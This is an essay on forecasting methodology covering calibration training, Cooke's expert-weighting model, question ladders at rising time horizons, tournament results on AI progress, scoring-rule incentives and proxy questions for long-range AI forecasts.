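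Feedback worked mainly by stopping people from saying 0% or 100%. Afterwards, most of their probabilities lay between 30% and 70%. Staying in that range suits a difficult choice between two periods of art, but it would be a bad habit on a question like whether Iceland will test a nuclear weapon, where the right probability is close to zero. When forecasters are unsure, they should move towards the base rate, which may be far from 50%.

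An older experiment by Oskamp, described in the same review by Lichtenstein and colleagues, also found that calibration training changed confidence but not accuracy. Psychology students judged from personality profiles whether men in hospital were psychiatric or medical patients. Calibration training lowered their average confidence from 78% to 74% and left their accuracy at 68%. Other students learned four simple rules drawn from statistics on such profiles, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, about as high as the best experts'.

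### Hubbard's claims for trivia training

Hubbard says about 80% of the people he trains become perfectly calibrated on trivia questions within a few hours. His data cover more than a thousand people from many industries. He also says the training improves real forecasts, such as technology executives' predictions about new products.

The first claim is plausible, but most of the evidence shows only that people who practise on trivia do better on trivia. An often-cited success with geologists also stayed within one kind of question, since they trained on past wells and then forecast new ones. Hubbard's evidence on real forecasts includes a comparison with a control group, but he didn't assign people to the groups at random, so those who took the course may have been better forecasters already. He also hasn't published the underlying data.

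Kelly and Mandel independently tested Hubbard's course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. About a week before the course and typically a day or two after it, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. The ranges they gave had been too narrow and became better calibrated. On true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Analysts who improved on one type of question were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made people less confident in general without making them better at knowing when they were right. The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice.

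A programme should find out whether people are overconfident or underconfident before training them. Lowering confidence only helps people who are overconfident, and the same person can be overconfident when estimating ranges and underconfident when answering yes-or-no questions.

### The Good Judgment Project's training

The best evidence on training for real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the US intelligence forecasting tournament. It randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, then had them forecast world events for about nine months. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports results from four such seasons. Mellers and colleagues had earlier reported results from the first two.

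The training took less than an hour. It taught people to find a comparison class (a set of similar past cases) and start from its base rate, average independent estimates, look for statistical models, adjust their estimates to fit the strength of new evidence, and watch for common biases. It also explained the difference between calibration and discrimination. In the first season, a second group instead learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and did just as well. In the third season, the training added advice about politics, such as working out what powerful people want.

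Each season had 100 to 150 questions, and the analysis covers people who answered more than 30 of them. The Brier scores in the table are half the published ones, because Chang and colleagues used the original formula, which gives twice the usual score on yes-or-no questions.

| Season | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
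| 2013–14 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

An improvement of about a tenth is small, but a lot for an hour's work. It appeared on questions as different as missile tests and no-fly zones, and the trained groups were still ahead at the end of each season.

Experience without training was less useful. In the second season, untrained veterans scored no better than untrained newcomers, and in the third they scored slightly worse. The veterans could see their own scores and rankings, so feedback alone apparently hadn't taught them much. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because each year the project moved the top 2% of each group into a separate group of superforecasters.

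### Which habits went with accuracy

In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the taught principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts marked as using comparison classes were significantly more accurate than the others, but forecasters ticked that box for only 580 of 4,627 classified explanations, about one in eight. The principles about probability, taken together, were also associated with better accuracy, while the political principles were not.

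People chose which boxes to tick, so this doesn't prove that comparison classes caused the improvement. Questions with obvious comparison classes may just be easier. Forecasts whose explanations mentioned a post-mortem (a review of what went wrong) scored much worse, but this doesn't show that reviewing mistakes harms forecasting. As Chang and colleagues point out, the likely reason is that people usually hold post-mortems after bad forecasts.

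Forecasters who updated more often also scored better in most seasons. Trained people updated more than untrained people, most noticeably in the third season (4.3 forecasts per question against 1.9), and in two of the four seasons this extra updating statistically explained part of the benefit of training. But the advantage of updating partly reflects the scoring method, which averaged each person's score over every day a question was open. Someone who reacted quickly to news therefore got better scores for all the remaining days. On a question about 2070, a forecaster can update for years without learning whether the updates were improvements.

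### What was taught and what was selected for

Training explains only a small part of the Good Judgment Project's success. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers) reports that the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, an official control group and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Those scores measure the project's whole system, so they aren't directly comparable with the 6% to 12% improvement that individuals gained from training. Still, most of the margin must have come from finding talented people, helping them work well and combining their forecasts.

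Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also give a rough idea of how far the selected people differed from the rest. If both groups set their alarm threshold to catch half of the events that really happen, ordinary forecasters would raise false alarms on about 31% of the events that don't happen, and superforecasters on about 16%. Talk of "superforecasting techniques" tends to obscure the role of selection. Teaching those techniques in a course doesn't reproduce the effect of selecting one person in fifty.

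In Chang and colleagues' data, forecasters did better if they scored well on numeracy tests and on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. But a combined measure of cognitive ability explained only about 4% to 6% of the differences in accuracy between people, a correlation of 0.2 to 0.25. Training helped strong and weak scorers by about the same amount, except in the first season, when the strongest scorers gained a little less.

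The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit research group, has developed the Forecasting Proficiency Test to find skilled forecasters. Its reasoning and forecasting tasks take far less time than building up a record in a tournament. A short test could let a programme on distant questions choose whom to train a year or more sooner. The weak correlations above are a reason not to rely on puzzles alone, and a test that includes actual forecasts should do better. However, researchers can only check such a test against questions that resolve soon.

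Forecasting skill seems to carry over from one subject to another. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people forecast the results of research before it is published. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 projects. People who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, enough that DellaVigna and Vivalt could identify a group of superforecasters. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than average, but repeat forecasters in general did not.

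People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, so an organiser who picks forecasters for their confidence could end up with a worse panel than one who picks at random. Expertise can still help, as the proliferation experts in the 25-year study beat the generalists, but a forecaster's record of answers is a better reason to trust them than their job title.

### Weighting experts by their answers in their own field

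The mathematician Roger Cooke built a method on that principle, known as the classical model, for panels of specialists. Alongside the main questions, each expert answers ten or twenty about their own field whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives the three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

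The model gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, stray at least as far from those percentages as this expert did. To find it, one calculates

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values in interval i and pᵢ is the share that should have been there. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least as large as D. Information, the second score, measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a very spread-out reference distribution. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two, and falls to zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

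In this invented example, three experts answer 20 questions and the cut-off is 0.05. The expected counts for a perfectly calibrated expert are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | D | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 80% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.105 | 2.0 | 0.21 | 20% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.0004 | 0% |

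Half of the true values fell outside C's 90% ranges, even though C sounds the most precise. Suppose the three now give probabilities of 40%, 70% and 90% that the largest AI data centre will use more than a certain amount of electricity in five years. The weighted forecast is 46%, compared with a simple average of 67%.

The weights can depend heavily on a few answers. If two of B's six misses, one at each end, had fallen just inside the range, B's statistical accuracy would have been 0.62 and B's weight would have risen from 20% to 60%. Those two answers about other things would alone have changed the forecast to 58%.

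The main dispute is whether weighting experts by their scores on some questions helps on others. Colson and Cooke's *Cross-validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) used 33 studies, setting the weights on 80% of the questions with known answers and testing them on the rest. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 when judged by the product of two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for how narrow their ranges were. The weighted panels were less statistically accurate on the held-out questions, but won because their ranges were much narrower. Someone who mainly wants calibration, as a forecaster of distant risks might, could reasonably prefer equal weights.

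The decision analyst Robert Clemen had earlier tested the weights by leaving out one question at a time, and found no reliable advantage for them. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method. Dropping a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the test then scores the weighted answers on that same question. The objection is fair, but the case for the weights then depends on a measure that rewards narrow ranges as well as calibrated ones.

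For AI, the questions with known answers could cover, for example, the cost of recent training runs or the scores of unreleased models. Specialists' answers would help to weight their forecasts of next year's costs and scores, but would give much less reason to trust the same weights for forecasts about 2060.

### From other subjects to other horizons

The skills most likely to carry over to other subjects are a general caution about certainty and the habit of starting from a comparison class. Caution carries over unreliably, and works best when the new questions have the same format and difficulty as the old ones. The evidence for comparison classes is only correlational, but it comes from real forecasts on many topics. A person's overall accuracy also persists across subjects, which is useful for selecting people but gives little guidance on how to train them. Knowledge of each new subject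 still has to be learned by studying it.

All these experiments changed the subject but kept the wait for an answer short, so they are not evidence that training carries over to questions with longer horizons. The trivia answers came the same day and the geopolitical ones mostly within a season. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain that the tournament's organisers chose questions that would resolve soon and whose probabilities seemed to lie between 10% and 90%. When they wrote in 2022, nobody had tested whether the same selection and training improve forecasts of very unlikely disasters, although a tournament on existential risk was about to collect such forecasts.

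There is still reason to expect some benefit, because most people are badly overconfident, and training reduces their overconfidence and is unlikely to make them equally underconfident. This argument may well be right for the date ranges people give for AI milestones, since overconfidence is worst for ranges. It is less convincing for yes-or-no questions. The forecasters in the 25-year study were already fairly well calibrated, and the Canadian analysts show that training can push people further in the wrong direction.

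Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, suspected that efforts to train calibration might be misplaced. Someone who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can always expect to be well calibrated. A forecaster who doesn't learn those outcomes, and to whom the events look alike, can expect this only if they consider the events independent.

Twenty questions about 2050 might all depend on whether AI progress stays fast. A forecaster who gives that a 50% chance should answer 50% to every question, and then either all twenty events will happen or none will. Their calibration will look terrible even if 50% was sensible. If the answers arrived one at a time, the forecaster would notice the pattern after two or three and change the remaining forecasts. Trivia questions have unrelated answers, so a trainee could practise on thousands without meeting this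 problem.

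## Asking the same question at rising time spans

In a question ladder, forecasters predict the same measured quantity for several dates, the nearest a few months away and the furthest many years away. They get a score for each forecast when its date arrives. The early scores show how quickly accuracy falls as the dates get further away, and they may also help us judge the forecasts that nobody can check yet.

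In 2022, Metaculus worked with Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, to ask forecasters to predict 30 quantities one, three, ten, 30 and 100 years ahead, including the computing power used in the largest AI training runs and annual investment in AI companies. The organisers looked for quantities with frequently updated data, a single trend line and a question that made sense at every time span. They offered $8,000 in prizes for accuracy on the one-year forecasts and another $8,000 on the three-year ones. For the longer-range forecasts, they offered $4,000 for comments instead.

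### Building a ladder for one AI quantity

Suppose the quantity is the computing power used to train the largest AI model. A programme starting in January 2027 could proceed like this:

1. Write the question once and change only the date. It might ask for the largest amount of computing power used to train any AI model, as estimated in a named public database on 1 July 2027 and on 1 January 2028, 2029, 2031 and 2035. These are steps of six months and one, two, four and eight years.
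2. Decide in advance what to do if the database closes or changes its method. A named person could, for example, apply the old method to the new data.
3. For each date, ask for a range with an 80% chance of containing the answer, and for the probability that the answer will exceed a threshold. Set each threshold where a simple extension of the past trend would put the quantity on that date.
4. Collect all five forecasts at one sitting, with reasons. Store two mechanical forecasts beside them, one assuming no change and one assuming that the trend continues.
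5. Score each step when its date comes, and start a new ladder every six months.

The threshold has to rise with the time span because the quantity grows. With a fixed threshold, "no" might be obvious at six months and "yes" obvious at eight years, so scores would be worst at the time spans in between. That pattern would reflect the threshold more than the forecaster's skill.

After four years, eight six-month steps will have resolved, along with seven one-year steps, five two-year steps and one four-year step. Because many of these 21 steps overlap, they provide fewer than 21 independent tests. For example, at most two of the five two-year steps cover separate periods. Ladders on other quantities add more information if they don't all depend on the same developments.

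A percentage score on an AI test is a poor choice for a question asked over long time spans, because it can't go above 100%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that leading tests often stop distinguishing between the best systems within two years of release. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Since then, many leading models have clustered in the high 80s. If forecasters had been asked in 2020 to predict MMLU scores at rising time spans, the questions about later years would have tested little except whether they expected scores to reach the ceiling.

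### Extending the curve past the last score

Suppose a forecaster's average Brier scores are 0.08 at one year, 0.11 at two and 0.14 at four. We want to know what to expect at 16 years. The score has risen by 0.03 each time the horizon doubled, so one natural guess is

score = 0.08 + 0.03 × log₂(years)

Another is a straight line in years. The best-fitting one (by least squares) is roughly

score = 0.065 + 0.0193 × years

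| Horizon | Invented score | Constant rise per doubling | Straight line in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 years | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4 years | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 8 years | not yet known | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 16 years | not yet known | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 50 years | not yet known | 0.25 | 1.03 |

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. At 16 years, the first curve still predicts a better score than that, while the second predicts a much worse one. The line must bend eventually, since a Brier score can't exceed 1, but we can't work out from that limit where it will bend.

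The three known scores can't show whether error follows the first curve or the line. The curve passes through them exactly and the line misses them by at most 0.006, far less than the noise. A calibrated forecaster who always says 10% or 90% expects a Brier score of 0.09, but the average over 50 independent questions typically strays from that by about 0.03. Ruling out the line from the first three steps would take several thousand independent questions at each. The eight-year step might need only a hundred, but we would have to wait eight years for the answers. Error also need not follow either one. In the 25-year study, error on border questions rose by only 0.01 between five and ten years, then by 0.08 between ten and 25.

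A score of 0.37 would indicate overconfidence as well as ignorance, because a forecaster has to be confident and wrong to do worse than 0.25. A ladder of time spans can reveal this problem early. If a trainee's 80% ranges contain the answer 80% of the time at six months, 70% at one year and 60% at two years, the ranges aren't widening fast enough as the time span grows. The trainee can correct that long before 2050, although results from the early steps can't show how wide a range for 2050 should be.

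### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to connect near and distant forecasts by the same people is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the others specialists in the risks concerned, answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change over short, medium and long horizons. They could earn rewards for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The XPT only partly asked the same question at rising time spans, because many of its near questions were about different outcomes, such as AI test scores, from its distant ones, such as human extinction.

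After four months of discussion, the two sides had barely changed each other's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about the long-run danger from AI. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. Karger and colleagues think people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when an embarrassing score was further off. The pattern also has a simpler possible explanation, since an unbiased person can expect ordinary progress over three years and disaster over eighty. Asking the same question at time spans in between would help to tell these explanations apart, because it would show where the two sides' forecasts start to diverge.

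The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

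Individual forecasters did not beat either of two mechanical rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. A programme that doesn't record a trend forecast alongside its trainees' forecasts could therefore mistake accuracy during a steady period for skill.

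The forecasters were most surprised by AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
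| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. In all these cases, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may reflect general optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI.

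### What a 9.7% forecast of the truth means

The 9.7% alone doesn't show that superforecasters were badly calibrated about AI. It covers only things that happened, and leaves out those that forecasters gave 10% and that didn't happen. With numerical questions, the probability also depends on how finely one divides the possible answers. Someone who gives each face of a fair die a one-in-six chance is perfectly calibrated, yet gives only 17% to whichever face comes up.

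The direction of the errors is more informative. Suppose each figure in the table is the probability that forecasters gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred. A calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Four independent figures would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters' did, about 0.1% of the time, and 24.6% or less, as the specialists' did, about 4% of the time. That would be strong evidence that superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress, and moderate evidence that specialists did.

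But the four results are not independent, since they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amounted to a single surprise, probabilities of 10% and 25% would be unremarkable. The truth is probably somewhere between that extreme and full independence. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because both answered the same questions. The specialists gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability as the other group did.

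### Short-run accuracy and views about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the more accurate participants did not hold different views about risks by 2100 from the less accurate ones. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The near-term record therefore did not show which side to believe about AI risk.

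Short-run skill could still help at long range despite this result. Nobody has yet scored the long-range forecasts, so the correlation is between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-range opinions, not their long-range accuracy. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 5%, skilled forecasters all say something close to 5%, and unskilled ones are scattered evenly above and below. Skill would then help a great deal, but its correlation with the forecasts would still be zero.

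The study might also have missed a real relationship. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of skill. If the true correlation between skill and views were 0.2, and only 30% of the variation in measured accuracy reflected skill, the expected correlation in the data would be 0.2 × √0.3, or about 0.11. With 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction. The participants were also much more alike in accuracy than the general public would be, which makes any relationship harder to see.

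More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, when researchers can test whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### AI forecasts since the tournament

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters every month, and often asks them to forecast the same quantity for several different years. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed,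 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030.

The test's small size makes the miss less striking. A reader pointed out under the post that the score came from 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the forecast, the four best models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different ones. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the score was bound to move in large jumps. Even so, 14% corresponds to about two problems, and a forecaster who had considered the test's size might have given a wider range.

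LEAP's survey from April and May 2026 used the "time horizon" defined by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes at a given success rate. The best model's horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. For the date when a model would reach eight hours, superforecasters gave a median of 2028 and experts 2030. So on this question, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. METR added a powerful new model to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so people who answered late could know more than people who answered early. A ladder should therefore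 record the date of every forecast.

The most complete recent comparison of AI forecasts with outcomes is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It covers 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey, most of them recruited through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030. Some also gave 80% ranges for their forecasts, and the last column of the table shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

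| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
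| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Of the 906 ranges, 702 (77%) contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. (The OSWorld figure may be a little generous, since Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66% after publication.) This overall result is encouraging, because people usually give ranges that are too narrow in trivia tests. But the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, so they are not independent tests. If everybody had given the same range for revenue, they would all have been right or all have been wrong.

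The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much. The fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

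As in the XPT, the camps were about equally accurate. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted results on the five AI tests about as well as people who expected them later. Some people in the later group expect test scores to rise quickly but don't think the scores are strong evidence of broader ability, so a year of fast progress on tests gives them little reason to change their minds.

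The AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes questions on topics including test scores, revenue and public opinion that will be resolved at the end of the year. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This ranking might not hold if progress slows, because people who always expect rapid change will look skilled in a period of rapid change.

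### RAND's case for milestones within two years

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. They argue that organisers must track accuracy on intermediate questions that resolve sooner, because nobody can yet be scored on forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. They want tournaments to identify which early indicators predict later capabilities and to compare machine learning researchers with superforecasters and prediction markets. They also recommend standard question formats, because a change of wording can shift the median forecast by decades.

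One precedent is an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were best calibrated. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This is some evidence that people can learn from answers about AI within a year, and that a good record in other subjects doesn't guarantee that they will.

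The proposal would produce many more scores than exist now. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed an earlier tournament with 111 questions, whose horizons ranged from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. Fewer would have remained open if all the questions had been limited to two years. It is harder to turn short-range accuracy into weights for long-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues call this an open problem and warn that someone calibrated on short-range, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. Until the problem is solved, the best reasons to run the tournaments are to improve forecasts for the next two years and to identify people who are already overconfident at that range.

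The same gap exists for AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how much worse they do on other kinds of question. An AI forecaster could answer hundreds of ladders for little money, which would make the scores at each early step much less noisy, but the eight-year step still could not be scored for eight years.

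### When the pace or the measure changes between steps

Asking the same question at rising time spans is most misleading when the quantity starts to behave differently after the short-term questions have resolved. For example, a time horizon of five hours that doubles every seven months will reach about 16 hours after one year. If the doubling time shortens to four months, it will reach 40 hours instead, and a forecaster who missed the change will be wrong by a factor of about 2.4. After four years, the same forecaster will be wrong by a factor of about 35.

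Something similar happened to a forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Early in 2026, METR's longest time horizon at 50% success was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. About a month later, the estimate already looked too low. Allowing for faster growth was sensible, but the forecaster couldn't yet tell from the data how much to allow.

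The measure itself can change at the same time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for revising the group's forecasts. One is that METR's new version of the test showed a faster trend than the old version, and another is that new models continued the rapid growth seen since 2024. A forecaster whose number turned out too low would want to know how much of the error came from the change in the test and how much from progress in AI.

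The 2025 survey had several problems of this kind. After OpenAI announced its o3 model, the survey gave a starting score of about 25% on FrontierMath, which came from OpenAI's own evaluation. But the final score came from Epoch AI, which had measured o3 at about 19%. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July. The starting figure for revenue used an August 2024 estimate for OpenAI. A corrected figure would have been $6.4 billion, and even tripling it, the higher of the growth rates forecasters often mentioned, would have given only $19 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so most of the miss came from growth that forecasters didn't expect.

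Averaging forecasts removes random errors but doesn't protect against surprises that every forecaster missed. Forecasts of the same question at different time spans can also share an error. Someone who underestimates the rate of growth will forecast too low at one year, two years and four years, so one mistaken assumption may produce all three bad scores. Trainees should therefore write down the growth rate behind their forecasts, so that they can correct it once and see how every later forecast changes.

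### Questions that can only resolve early as "yes"

Many AI questions, like the one about 2070, can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. This distorts early scores even for a perfect forecaster.

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to each of 100 unrelated events happening within eight years, and 30 of them do happen, at a steady rate. After two years, about nine have happened. A programme that scores each question as it resolves will show the forecaster nine forecasts of 30%, all resolved "yes", and a Brier score of 0.49. Raising all the probabilities in response would be a mistake, because once all 100 questions have resolved, the forecaster will be perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.21.

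The remedy is to withhold each question's score until its deadline, even when the answer is already known. A ladder can still provide early feedback because it includes a separate question for the two-year date. The same forecaster would have given each event about a 9% chance of happening by then, and nine in 100 did.

Quantities that record the best result so far have the same bias. The experts' forecast of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030 turned out too low within weeks. A quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60%, and nobody can show that they were too high until the end of 2030. People therefore tend to learn about underestimates before overestimates. This is a reason to distrust any tally of long-range AI forecasts that have "already" failed, though it doesn't explain the 2025 survey's results, which came after its deadline. It also affects very large collections of resolved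 questions, because they can't include the long questions that are still open. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), for example, reports generally good calibration on about a million resolved questions with horizons from hours to years.

Early resolution can also reward people for stating probabilities they don't believe. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined a rule that some websites used, which in effect averages a forecaster's Brier score over the time the question was actually open. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. The forecaster states a probability p for the first two weeks and zero afterwards. The expected penalty is

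0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

If the event happens, the score covers only those two weeks. If it doesn't, they are two of the 52 weeks scored, so a forecast that was much too high hardly affects the score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%.

Some forecasters notice such incentives. Sempere and Lawsen quote one from the top 1% on a forecasting website, discussing whether the US government would sue a large technology company. A "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" would probably take five years to resolve, by which time the forecaster expected not to care. Others may drift towards high numbers without planning to, because high numbers earn them more points.

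Dividing the total penalty by the question's scheduled length, with no penalty for the days after an early answer, removes this incentive. Both terms in the example are then multiplied by 2/52, and the best forecast is again 10%.

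## Choosing early questions that say something about the distant one

A question ladder works for quantities that somebody can measure at every step. Some target questions are about a single event, and forecasters learn little from asking whether it will happen by an early date if nearly everyone expects a "no". They can instead use a proxy question, a different question that resolves early and whose answer bears on the target. For the question about superhuman AI, which had a deadline of 2072, Tereick's proxy was whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2027 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians.

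If the proxy were perfect, AI would win the medal if and only if it later became superhuman, so we could infer the target's outcome from the proxy's. Tereick uses two measures from statistical testing to describe how far a real proxy falls short of this. Sensitivity is the probability that the proxy happens, given that the target will, and specificity is the probability that the proxy doesn't happen, given that the target won't.

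### What one answer is worth

Suppose forecasters give a proxy a 30% chance of happening, and give the target a 20% chance if the proxy happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, the proxy happens in 300, and the target happens in 60 of those. The proxy doesn't happen in the other 700, and the target happens in 35 of those.

- The target's probability is 95 in 1,000, or 9.5%.
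- Sensitivity is 60 out of 95, or 63%.
- Specificity is 665 out of 905, or 73%.

Those last two figures are weaker than they look. If a proxy has no connection to the target, its sensitivity and specificity always add up to 100%. A proxy with a 30% chance of happening, for example, would have a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%. Here the two add up to only 136%.

We can also ask how much uncertainty the answer would remove. Before the proxy resolves, the target's Brier uncertainty is 0.095 × 0.905, or 0.0860. Afterwards it will be 0.2 × 0.8 or 0.05 × 0.95, which averages 0.0813 when weighted by the chance of each answer. So the answer removes about 5.5% of the uncertainty. There is a shortcut:

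share removed = p(1 − p)(a − b)² ÷ t(1 − t)

where p is the chance of the proxy, a and b are the target's chances with and without it, and t is the target's overall chance. The gap between a and b is squared, so a proxy that shifts the forecast by a few points is worth very little.

Question writers usually have to give up some specificity to gain sensitivity, and vice versa. Tereick points out that it is easy to get perfect specificity by asking whether the target itself will happen within five years. That question can resolve "yes" only if the target does, but it will miss most of the futures in which the target eventually happens. The table compares three invented proxies for the same 9.5% target.

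| Proxy | Chance | Target if yes | Target if no | Sensitivity | Specificity | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30% | 20% | 5% | 63% | 73% | 5.5% |
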